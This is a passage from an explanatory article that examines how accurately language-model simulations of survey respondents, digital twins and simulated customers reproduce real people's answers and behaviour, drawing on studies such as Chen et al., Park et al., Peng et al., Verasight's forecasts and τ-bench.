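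Chen and colleagues compared the overall distribution of the models' answers with the human one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and at most 1. When the models gave probabilities, the divergence on the American questions was between 0.011 and 0.023, which they describe as essentially the human distribution. But the divergence can be small even when the error is large. If 60 per cent of people support a policy and a simulation returns 75 per cent, it is only 0.019. When the models chose single answers, the divergence was higher, between 0.056 and 0.090.

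To judge the models' predictions for individuals, Chen and colleagues built a lookup table from half of the real participants. For each person in the other half, the table predicts the most common answer among people with similar characteristics. It was right 58.9 per cent of the time on the American questions, and no model did better. On the World Values Survey, it was right 38.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for the best model. So a company that already has survey data on a question gains nothing from simulating individuals' answers to it. But the table requires real answers to the question being predicted, so a researcher who simulates a survey because nobody has run it cannot build one.

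The difference between groups was the larger problem. Chen and colleagues measured it with η² (eta squared), the share of variation in the answers that lies between groups rather than within them. In the invented example at the start of this section, η² is 2.3 per cent for the real groups and 16 per cent for the simulated ones. Political views account for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but they accounted for up to 67 per cent in the models' answers.

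Chen and colleagues call this a roughly forty-fold exaggeration. But η² uses squared differences, so the groups are six or seven times too far apart if the total variation is about the same. They also describe their result as the opposite of flattening, by which they mean the loss of differences between groups. Differences within groups may still be lost, and that loss can be part of the reason η² is high.

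They also found large gap ratios when they compared the highest and lowest groups on each question. When Sonnet 4.6 chose single answers, its median ratio was 2.3 on the American questions and 2.5 on the World Values Survey. Across all models, the medians ranged from 1.3 to 4.7.

These figures are probably too high, because the simulated groups were small. Dividing a hundred simulated people evenly among seven political categories leaves about 14 in each. If every person had an 18 per cent chance of giving a particular answer, luck alone would typically produce a gap of more than 25 percentage points between the highest and lowest categories. The real results come from thousands of people, so luck affects them far less.

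But luck can't explain the most extreme cases. Simulated people at different levels of education differed by 74 points on whether the government or people themselves should be responsible for providing for everyone, compared with less than 5 points among real people.

On both surveys, the more capable model, Sonnet 4.6, exaggerated the influence of group membership more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did. Both models were also sensitive to the layout of the question. On the American survey, reversing the order of the answer options changed about a tenth of their answers, whereas running the same prompt twice changed only 1 to 3 per cent.

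Giving a model a persona may not improve even the overall match with people's answers. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, asked two open models 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey, with and without a persona. The personas had up to eight attributes, such as age, income and religion. Across more than 70,000 answers, the personas did not clearly improve the overall match and often made it worse. Most questions changed little, and most of the decline was in a few questions and among underrepresented groups.

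This is limited evidence against current simulations, because the two models were Llama 2 from 2023, with 13 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with only 4 billion, and the personas did not mention political views. It is still a reason to run every simulation once without personas. If the total stays the same, the personas have contributed only the differences between groups, which are the least reliable part of the results.

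### Why some simulated groups are too similar

In some tests, simulations understated group differences. For *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight built the best simulation it could and compared it with its own surveys. The error was 10 to 14 points within party groups, compared with 6.6 overall, and the simulated groups were too close to an even split. In Verasight's test on the 2026 Senate elections, the simulation got the direction of most demographic differences right but made them too small.

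One reason for the mixed results may be that the same fault can have opposite effects. Suppose that every persona gives the answer most common in its group, as may happen when preference training or a low temperature makes the likeliest answer nearly certain. The result depends on whether the groups have the same majority:

| Real support in two equal groups (%) | Simulated support (%) | Gap ratio | Error in the total (points) |
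|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 45 | 100 and 0 | 6.7 | −2.5 |
| 60 and 55 | 100 and 100 | 0 | +42.5 |

In the first case, the groups seem to disagree completely, but the total is almost right. In the second, a small real difference disappears and the total is far too high. Pew's two findings, exaggerated differences and nearly universal answers, could therefore have the same cause.

This can't explain the Senate test, in which the model gave probabilities instead of single answers. A model that is unsure how a person will vote can give a probability near 50 per cent, which makes its estimates for groups with many such people too close to the middle. The largest errors were indeed among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose votes are hard to predict from their profiles. But asking for probabilities doesn't always produce moderate estimates for groups. The models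 that Chen and colleagues tested exaggerated the influence of group membership with both kinds of prompt.

The topic probably matters as well. Republicans and Democrats already vote so differently that a simulation has little room to exaggerate the gap, whereas confidence in banks barely depends on politics, so a simulation can exaggerate that gap much more. These explanations remain guesses, because Verasight's Senate test and the study by Chen and colleagues also used different models and personas. Researchers can't use the gap ratio from one topic to correct results on another, because a simulation may exaggerate the gap on one and understate it on the other.

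### Questions a model may have seen before

A model can match a survey's overall result because that result was in its training data. News sites report Trump's approval rating every week, so a model can reproduce it without simulating anyone. In Verasight's best simulation, the error was about 2 points on Trump's approval and up to 12.8 points on newer questions.

If a model has memorised survey results, this is likely to improve the accuracy of its totals more than its group results, because news reports usually give the total and seldom the full table. Memorisation may therefore partly explain why the totals are good and the group results are bad. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their surveys may have been in the training data, but argue that this would, if anything, have helped the totals without removing the other errors.

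In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, and put those questions to 2,000 American adults. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, compared the results with answers from GPT-5.2, which was prompted to answer as each participant given traits such as age, income, party and 2024 vote. Across 52 single-answer questions, the simulated share choosing an option differed from the real share by 14.5 percentage points on average. The average error was 12.1 points on politics and 23.4 on health care.

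| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Are restrictions on Black Lives Matter protests acceptable? | 2.5 |
| Is capitalism working for the average American? | 3.4 |
| Would you visit a "Trump Land" theme park? | 3.8 |
| Who is responsible for the war in Ukraine? | 5.3 |
| Is customer service getting better or worse? | 27 |
| Do workers who know AI face less risk of losing their job? | 29 |
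| Have you received inadequate medical care? | 30 |
| Do employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones? | 33 |

Morris and Leff attribute the differences to how much the training data cover a topic and how strongly opinions depend on traits in the persona. The theme park question suggests that the second can be enough for a model to predict answers to a new question accurately. No such park exists, so the model is unlikely to have memorised a poll about it, but how someone voted in 2024 strongly predicts whether they would go. By contrast, whether someone has had bad medical care depends on personal history that the persona doesn't include.

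On questions that allowed several answers, GPT-5.2 usually picked only one or two. It never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40 per cent of the participants selected. Morris and Leff excluded these questions from the averages and advise against simulating them.

They also found that a 10-point difference between two options' real shares corresponded to only an 8.2-point difference in their simulated shares on average. They interpret this slope of 0.82 as a tendency towards even distributions, but a slope below 1 doesn't necessarily imply one. The slope is the correlation between the simulated and real shares multiplied by the ratio of their spreads. If the correlation was below 0.82, which is plausible with errors of this size, the simulated shares were more spread out than the real ones. The same data can therefore contain both nearly universal answers and a slope below 1.

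An election that hasn't happened yet is a stricter test, because its result can't be in any training data. Five weeks before the 2026 midterms, Verasight finalized its forecasts for 14 Senate races. For each state, it drew 1,000 personas from a detailed table of the types of people who live there. It had adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in 2026, estimated each persona's probability of voting for each party.

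| | Simulation | Average of polls |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error), which gives large misses more weight. An 8-point error in the margin means each candidate's share is off by about 4 points. The polls were not very accurate either. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that they captured the direction of the election but generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

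Most of the difference in error between the simulation and the polls comes from the simulation's larger lean. The squared typical error is the squared average error plus the variance of the errors between races, so removing the lean leaves about 6 points of error for the simulation and about 5 for the polls. Fourteen races are too few to establish that this remaining difference is real. The simulation's lean may be larger because Verasight had tied the personas to the 2024 election, when Republicans did better. Pollsters could ask people about their current views, but the model had to infer how opinion had changed since 2024.

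The simulation did fairly well for a forecast without new interviews, but this was partly because the personas contained a great deal of information from real voters. GPT-6 Sol's contribution should be judged by how much it improves on a forecast that repeats the last election's result in each state.

### Predicting the effects of experiments

Some of the best results for simulated respondents come from experiments. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants in nationally representative American samples. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message and others do not, and researchers compare the two groups' answers. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 play a variety of Americans in each condition and calculated the simulated effects the same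 way.

Across 476 experimental effects, the correlation between GPT-4's simulated results and the real ones was 0.85. GPT-4 did at least as well as people who had tried to forecast the results. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that had not been published and so could not have been in GPT-4's training data, which is strong evidence that the model did not just recall the answers.

Caricature can cancel out of an experiment's average effect, just as a constant error does. Suppose a message raises support by 6 points in one group and by 2 in another group of the same size. If a simulation shows a rise of 12 points in the first group and a fall of 4 in the second, the real and simulated average effects are both 4 points. A campaign that sends everyone the same message could rely on the simulated average, but one that used the simulation to choose recipients would wrongly leave out the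 second group, where the message actually raises support.

A correlation shows whether larger simulated effects go with larger real ones, regardless of their absolute size. If the real effects are 1, 3 and 5 points and the simulated ones are 3, 9 and 15, the correlation is 1. GPT-4's predicted effects tended to be too large. A researcher could still use them to choose the more promising of two experiments, but the number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. If the predicted effect is three times the real one, a study planned around it would have about a ninth of the participants it needs.

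The correlation also depends on how much the effects differ, because telling a powerful treatment from a useless one is easier than ranking 20 similar messages. Hewitt and colleagues found weaker agreement in nine megastudies, which test many treatments for the same purpose at once. Companies and campaigns often have to choose among similar messages, so the correlation for them is likely to be lower than 0.85.

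### Ranking new products

In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025) tested simulated customers on data from 57 Colgate-Palmolive surveys about personal care products. The 9,300 respondents had rated how likely they were to buy each product on a scale from 1 to 5.

When the researchers asked language models for a number, the ratings were distributed unrealistically. They therefore had the simulated customers say in their own words whether they would buy the product. Software then compared the embedding of each reply with those of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and converted the similarities into probabilities for the five ratings. A lukewarm reply could count partly as a 3 and partly as a 4, which preserved nuance that a single number loses.

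The headline result is that this method reached 90 per cent of human test–retest reliability. That does not mean that 90 per cent of the simulated answers were right. Even two surveys of real people about the same products give slightly different averages, so they don't correlate perfectly. The score compares the simulation with that limit:

score = correlation of simulated with human averages / correlation of two sets of human averages

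If the two human sets correlate at 0.80 and the simulation correlates with people at 0.72, the score is 0.72 / 0.80 = 90 per cent. This is a fair way to allow for noise in the human data, because no simulation should be expected to predict chance differences. But a high or a low correlation can produce the same percentage, so readers need both correlations.

They also need to know what the researchers correlated. *AI digital twins* get similar scores for a different achievement.

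In an example from *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins matched 72 per cent of individual answers, or 88 per cent after adjusting for how consistently people repeat their own answers. The Colgate-Palmolive score is based on each product's average rating, so it doesn't show whether any simulated customer resembled a real one, or whether simulated young and old customers differed as much as real ones did.

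The simulated distributions of ratings were also fairly realistic. They scored above 0.85 on a similarity measure where identical distributions score 1, which means the share of ratings at or below any point on the scale was typically off by less than 15 percentage points.

The model is unlikely to have memorised the results, since they came from a company's internal surveys of product ideas. But it could draw on the many reviews people have written of toothpaste and similar products. Some of the researchers worked for Colgate-Palmolive, which would benefit from cheaper surveys, just as Verasight benefits from demand for surveys of people.

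Verasight was much more pessimistic about market research. Morris and Leff report that simulated answers on brand awareness and product tests were far less accurate than those on politics. Both findings may be right, because Verasight measured how many points each percentage was off, while the 90 per cent score mainly reflects whether products that people like more also get higher simulated ratings. The methods also differed, since Verasight had the model choose from a list of answers.

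### Which results survive caricature

Simulated averages are most accurate when the errors of different groups cancel out, as in the invented example. How much they cancel depends on each group's share of the population. If the first group made up 80 per cent of the population instead of half, the overall error would be 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10 points. A simulation that gives a good national average can therefore give a poor one for a town where one group dominates, even if the personas' answers stay the same.

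Rankings can be right even when the averages are wrong, because exaggeration doesn't change the order of products or experiments if it affects them all in the same way. They become unreliable when the items are close together. When Chen and colleagues tested whether Sonnet 4.6 could identify the group most likely to hold an opinion, it picked the wrong group in 50 per cent of the American comparisons and 72 per cent of the international ones. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal groups does a company little harm, but a simulation that exaggerates the gap makes the choice look important.

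Familiar questions are the safest to simulate, especially those on which the persona's party nearly determines the answer, but human polls usually exist for these already. The best evidence that simulations can work beyond such questions comes from the unpublished experiments and the Colgate-Palmolive surveys. In both cases, the evidence is about how well simulations rank average results.

Simulations are least reliable for subgroup results and the spread of opinion, because errors there don't cancel out as they can in an overall average. The weakest results are for small groups on new questions, and there are usually few real answers to check them against. A simulation can produce a thousand respondents from such a group as easily as ten, but the larger sample only reduces random variation. If the simulated group's support for a policy is 15 points too high, adding respondents won't correct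 it.

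## Describing a person instead of a group

If a prompt says only that a woman is Black and votes Republican, a language model has to infer everything else about her from training text about such people. Even replacing a racial label with a surname makes the output less stereotyped, so adding much more detail about her seems a natural remedy. How well this works depends on whether a real person supplies the details or a model invents them.

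### Life stories written by a model

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested an easy way to get personal details, which is to have a model invent them. They drew 1,000 people per US state from census data, which gave only each person's age, sex, race and state. Language models then expanded these descriptions to different degrees. Some personas gained facts such as income and occupation, others also gained political views and hobbies, and the most detailed were free-form life stories. Six open models produced about a million personas in total.

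The simulated vote favoured the Democrats more when a model had written more of the persona. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast their votes in the 2024 presidential election, the bare census descriptions came closest to the real result. With full life stories, Kamala Harris won every state, whereas Donald Trump had actually won 31 of the 50. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted the same way, although those results were probably in the training data. Using one model to write the personas and another to vote did not remove the shift, and neither did instructions to be neutral.

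The drift also appeared in questions unrelated to elections. As the invented detail increased, more personas chose a $35,000 car with low emissions over a dirtier one for $25,000, and the musical *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so the results show that invented details change a simulation's answers but can't show which answers are right.

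The cause may be in the stories. Li and colleagues found that the stories became more positive and more emotional as the models wrote more. Words such as "proud" and "community" were common, while hardship hardly appeared. A model that reads such a story may well infer that the person is a progressive voter.

In the silicon samples of Argyle and colleagues, the model supplied only how each kind of person votes, and a survey supplied how common each kind is. When a model writes the personas, it supplies both, and each invented detail also influences the next. Suppose 45 per cent of a state's voters are Democrats, and each invented detail multiplies the odds of a Democratic vote by 1.2 on average. After n details, the odds are

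(45 / 55) × 1.2ⁿ

Five details raise the Democratic share to 67 per cent, and ten raise it to 84 per cent. With ten details, the share reaches 73 per cent even for a state where only 30 per cent are Democrats. Invented biographies can still widen the range of opinions, as they did in Yao's experiment, but that doesn't necessarily make the sample representative.

### Two hours of interview

Park and colleagues instead got the details from people, through the two-hour interviews they used to build their digital twins. The latest version of their study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, to simulate the participants' answers to the General Social Survey. They removed 27 survey questions that were also asked in the interview, which left 150.

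Their accuracy score compares each twin with its person's own consistency:

accuracy score = share of a person's answers that the twin matches / share that the person repeats two weeks later

If a participant repeats 80 of 100 answers and the twin matches 68, the score is 68 / 80 = 0.85.

The score can be high without any information about individual participants, and it can exceed 1. Predicting the most common answer to each question for every participant would match 59.3 per cent of the answers. Participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their own answers, so this method would score about 0.75 (59.3/79.5). The score can exceed 1 when people answer inconsistently. For example, a person might give their preferred answer to yes-or-no questions 80 per cent of the time. Their answers to the same question on two occasions would then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time, but a twin that always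 gives the preferred answer would be right 80 per cent of the time and score 1.18 (80/68).

| What the prediction is based on | Matching answers (%) | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3 | 0.75 |
| Age, gender, race, party and ideology | 60.4 | 0.77 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7 | 0.76 |
| The interview | 69.4 | 0.88 |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3 | 0.88 |
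| The interview and the other answers | 72.8 | 0.92 |

The demographic prompt was barely better than giving everyone the same answer. Using the interview closed half the gap between that method and the consistency of people's own answers, and using both the interview and survey answers closed two thirds.

Part of the improvement came from looking up facts in the interviews. Participants stated the answer to about a tenth of the questions, and the answer was either stated or could be inferred from the interviews for 41 per cent. For example, a participant who had been on disability benefits for 17 years was unlikely to have a supervisor at work. For questions on political attitudes, the share stated or implied was only 26 per cent. The interviews almost never showed how someone would play economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to give a stranger. In these games, twins built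 from interviews were no more accurate than twins built from demographics.

More information also reduced caricature. The average correlation between an attitude and the person's ideology was 0.57 in the demographic simulation, compared with 0.26 among the real participants. It fell to 0.38 when the simulation used interviews and survey answers. Twins built from interviews alone still agreed slightly more often with a demographic prediction (72 per cent) than with the person they represented (69 per cent). Twins built from interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73 per cent) than with the demographic prediction (69 per cent).

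The twins were still poor at showing how an experiment's effects differ between groups. Across five experiments, Park and colleagues compared the effects on pairs of groups, such as men and women. Among people, two of the 30 differences were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. The twins with the most information showed 12 significant differences, 11 of which were absent from the human data.

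### Gaps in accuracy between groups

A simulation can become more accurate on average and still be less accurate for some groups than for others. Park and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups that the model simulated best and worst. The last column shows the corresponding gap in how often people repeated their own answers.

| Groups compared by | Demographics only | Interview | Interview and survey | People themselves |
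|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 7.9 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Race | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

Interviews alone clearly narrowed the accuracy gap by education and slightly narrowed the one by income. The reduction for ideology could be due to chance. The gap by race doubled because accuracy rose more for some racial groups than for others, though it rose for all of them. Some gap is expected because people in certain groups change their own answers more often, and the racial gap with interviews is about as large as the racial gap in how consistently people repeat their own answers.

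Interviews looked more useful in an earlier analysis with GPT-4o, where they narrowed the gap by ideology from 14.0 to 8.6 points and the gap by race from 3.4 to 2.2. But with Opus 5.5, the ideology gap was only 7.9 points with demographic prompts alone, which left less for interviews to correct.

### Nineteen new studies

The Pew Research Center found that its own digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, and the largest academic test was also discouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of 1,784 Americans by giving GPT-4.1 all of each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. The questions had taken almost two and a half hours to answer on average. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they approved of hiring algorithms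 or would share a piece of misinformation.

Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers for each outcome.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
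|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full personas were no more accurate than the short demographic ones, since a difference of 0.002 could easily be due to chance. But they were better at ranking people. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two similar people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Their demographic twins might both answer 3, while their full twins answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full twins show who feels less in control. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, about the same as between height and intelligence.

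Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The twins were too alike, and their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers infer that the twins also relied on stereotypes, because the full twins' answers were closer to those of the demographic twins than to those of the people themselves. The twins were less accurate for some groups than for others. They leaned towards certain opinions: they were more trusting of other people, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of hiring algorithms. They were also too rational, and answered factual questions almost perfectly.

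Any predictor that minimizes average squared error would show the first two of these findings to some extent. If its predictions have a correlation of r with people's answers, their standard deviation is only r times that of the answers. With weak information, the best guesses therefore cluster around the average, and two sets of guesses from the same model will resemble each other more than either resembles people's answers.

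The twins' hyper-rationality is harder to dismiss. People tend to stay with a preselected option, which is called the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one, so in the famous one they were probably reproducing the published result.

Peng and colleagues' simulations were least accurate for people with less education, people with lower incomes, and people at the extremes of politics and religious attendance. Park and colleagues also had the most trouble with people who had not finished high school and those with household incomes under $10,000. But when they used interviews, political moderates were among the groups they simulated least accurately, contrary to Peng and colleagues' result. This may be because Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, which favours people whose answers lie in the middle of the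 scale, while Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the survey.

### Why the two verdicts differ

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers correlating different things. Suppose Ann and Ben rate their trust in three institutions from 0 to 10, and their twins both give the same ordinary answers.

| | Family | Banks | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 3 |
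| Either twin | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Across the three questions, the twins' ratings correlate with Ann's at 0.99 and with Ben's at 0.97. But the twins give the same rating on each question, so they cannot show which person is more trusting. For personality and the economic games, Park and colleagues' main figures are correlations across each person's scores, while Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each outcome.

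Park and colleagues also report the correlation across people, which is much lower than the correlation within a person. For twins built from interviews, the correlation for personality traits was 0.83 within a person and 0.56 across people. For the economic games, it was 0.48 within a person and 0.11 across people.

This doesn't explain everything, because the interview twins still reached a correlation of 0.57 across people on survey questions with ordered answers. That figure estimates the correlation between underlying opinions, which is usually higher than the correlation between the answers themselves, but it is well above 0.20.

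The model and the format of the information also seem to matter little. GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1, gained nine points from the interviews. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23. Survey answers helped Park and colleagues' twins as much as interviews did, so the lack of a conversation can't explain the other twins' weaker results.

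The most likely reason is that Park and colleagues gave their survey twins information more closely related to the questions. Those twins saw a person's answers to one part of the General Social Survey and predicted answers to the rest. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations that the original 500 questions didn't cover. To see how much those questions could reveal, they trained a conventional statistical program on other participants' answers to each new outcome. Even with 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Peng and colleagues' twins did as well as the program did with about 180 participants, even though they had seen no answers to the new questions. Park and colleagues' results were just as weak for economic games, which their interviews didn't cover either.

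Peng and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. Their twins' answers correlated less with people's answers on politics than on other topics, although the twins' personas included party and ideology. The political studies may have asked about less familiar matters, such as what people think of someone who donates to both parties.

Both teams can therefore be right about the questions they studied. Three members of Park's team, including Park, founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. They collected the data and did the first analyses before founding it, but made the later revisions afterwards.

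### Giving the part to a base model

Another explanation is that much of the problem comes from using assistant models, whose knowledgeable, agreeable character interferes when they play an uninformed or bad-tempered voter. A base model has no such character. If its prompt is a first-person life story followed by a survey question, the most likely continuation is an answer from the same narrator.

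The life story can come from a real person's survey answers, as in the backstories Argyle and colleagues gave to GPT-3. Researchers can also have the base model write thousands of stories, ask each narrator about their age, party and so on, and keep a set that matches the population. This selection could correct an excess of Democrats like the one Li and colleagues found, but it would not correct a trait nobody asked about, such as unusual cheerfulness.

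Some evidence supports the argument. Grief-Albert and colleagues matched the spread of real answers more closely when they used base models, and *SimBench* found that base models did best on questions that divide people. The twins also knew too much and showed too much goodwill, which seems to come from the model's character as an assistant.

In the trust game, a player sends part of a sum to a stranger, the amount triples, and the stranger decides how much to return. Park and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 sent half when it had no information about the player, and that twins of every kind sent between 51 and 59 per cent on average. The real participants sent 68 per cent.

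Other evidence suggests that using base models would solve only part of the problem. Murthy and colleagues found that models without preference training were also less varied than people, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that a base model already neglected race and religion.

Park and colleagues also measured the effects of information and training separately. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the same questions, so that it would answer like a survey respondent instead of an assistant. With only demographic information, the trained model matched 62.2 per cent of answers. The untrained model matched 69.0 per cent when it had the interviews and survey answers, and the trained model matched 75.2 per cent with the same information. More information about the person therefore helped more than training, although training an assistant in this way does not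 turn it into a base model.

Peng and colleagues tried Centaur, a Llama-based model trained to predict human behaviour, and it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suspect that the older Llama model or the format of their prompts may explain the result. Neither team gave its detailed personas to an ordinary base model, which would be the most direct test. For now, the case for using base models is fairly good for producing realistic variety but weak for predicting what a particular person would say.

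### The price of a detailed persona

The most accurate personas require collecting the kind of human data that simulation was supposed to replace. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. After that, each answer cost about 0.3 cents from an interview twin, compared with 12 cents from a participant in the second round. At those prices, $60 buys about 500 human answers, so a twin has to answer more than 500 questions to be cheaper than going back to the person.

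This overstates the cost of the interview, because the $60 also covered the surveys. A shorter interview might also be enough. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, the share of matching answers fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. But the remaining fifth still touched on many subjects, which a short interview might not do.

If a public survey has already asked a question, the published result may be better than any twin. The 2022 General Social Survey matched the overall distribution of the participants' answers more closely than the best twins did. Twins are therefore most useful to someone who will ask the same people many new questions on subjects the interview covered.

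Long interviews also miss some of the people pollsters hope to reach through simulation. Only 2.3 per cent of Park and colleagues' participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6 per cent. This group's twins were also among the least accurate, so long interviews help least with the people for whom other data are scarcest.

Detailed personas also raise questions of consent. The interviews covered arrests, debts, illness and drug use. Park and colleagues replaced participants' names but warned participants that full anonymity was hard to achieve and that future models might infer more about them. For 25 years after the study, participants can ask for their data to be deleted. The researchers have not released the interviews or the twins built from them.

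That protects the participants, but Peng and colleagues complain that it makes the results harder to check. They built their twins from a public dataset that has been downloaded about 15,000 times. Other researchers can therefore repeat the work, but anyone who downloads the data can also build a twin of each participant and ask it anything.

Someone who agrees to an interview can still decline a particular question. Park and colleagues told their automated interviewer to change the subject if a participant refused to answer for privacy reasons. Researchers can later ask a twin built from that interview the same question, and its response will be a guess at the answer the participant withheld.

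## Simulated users as testers of AI systems

A user simulator plays the human in a conversation with an AI system. It doesn't have to match a particular person, unlike a digital twin, which researchers judge by whether it gives the same answers as the person it copies. But the AI system responds to what the simulator writes, so a fault in the simulator changes the system's score. For example, if a simulated customer gives the order number before anyone asks for it, the test can't show whether the system would have asked.

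### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of AI agents in customer service. An agent here is a language model that can act through software tools, not a simulated person. It works for an invented shop or airline, has to follow a written policy, and can look up or change entries in a database. GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see.

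In one task, GPT-4 plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and brief. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the agent has to look up the prices, tell her that she would save $54.04 with the return and $41.64 with the exchange, and return the bottle.

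When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the only correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the required information:

score = (1 if the database is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 if the information is there, otherwise 0)

This makes the test cheap and objective, because nobody has to judge the conversation, whatever course it takes. Yao and colleagues rewrote each instruction until it allowed only one outcome. But the check misses some mistakes. For example, an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would break the policy and still pass.

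Repeating the tasks shows how consistent an agent is. GPT-4o passed 61 per cent of the shop tasks on average, but its chance of passing the same task in all eight attempts was below 25 per cent. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation between attempts came from the customer's wording. If simulated customers vary less than real ones, as simulated survey respondents usually do, an agent will look more reliable than it is.

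The simulated customers made mistakes too. One accepted the agent's recommendation of a lamp without checking the lamp's features. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers also overlook things and that a good agent should cope with that. This defence is fair only if simulated customers make the same mistakes as people.

### People in the customer's place

To find out, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with people. They recruited 451 American adults to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, and compared four aspects of their behaviour:

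| Aspect | Example of a measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of at most three words (%) | 29.0 | 1.0 (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty (%) | 7.3 | 14.6 (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that change strategy (%) | 8.4 | 19.1 (GPT-4o) |

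In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, in the same role, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273." The person needed eight messages to finish the task and GPT-4o needed three.

The researchers turned each comparison into a Dice score, a standard measure of overlap. If M is the simulator's figure and H is the figure for people, then

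Dice = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people in 15.3 per cent, which gives a score of 48. For short messages, the score is only 7. Because the score depends on the ratio of the two figures, a small difference in a rare behaviour can change it a lot. In a smaller experiment, people asked for clarification in 0.8 per cent of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, which gives a score of zero.

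The average Dice scores for the four aspects, D₁ to D₄, make up two thirds of the User-Sim Index. The fifth component is based on the calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and with human customers, weighting each level by its number of tasks. The sixth component is based on MAE, the average distance between the simulator's and people's answers to a survey about the agent after each conversation, as a share of the scale.

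User-Sim Index = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 · (1 − ECE) + 100 · (1 − MAE)] / 6

| | Style | Information | Clarification | Errors | Agent's success | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People compared with each other | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
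| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

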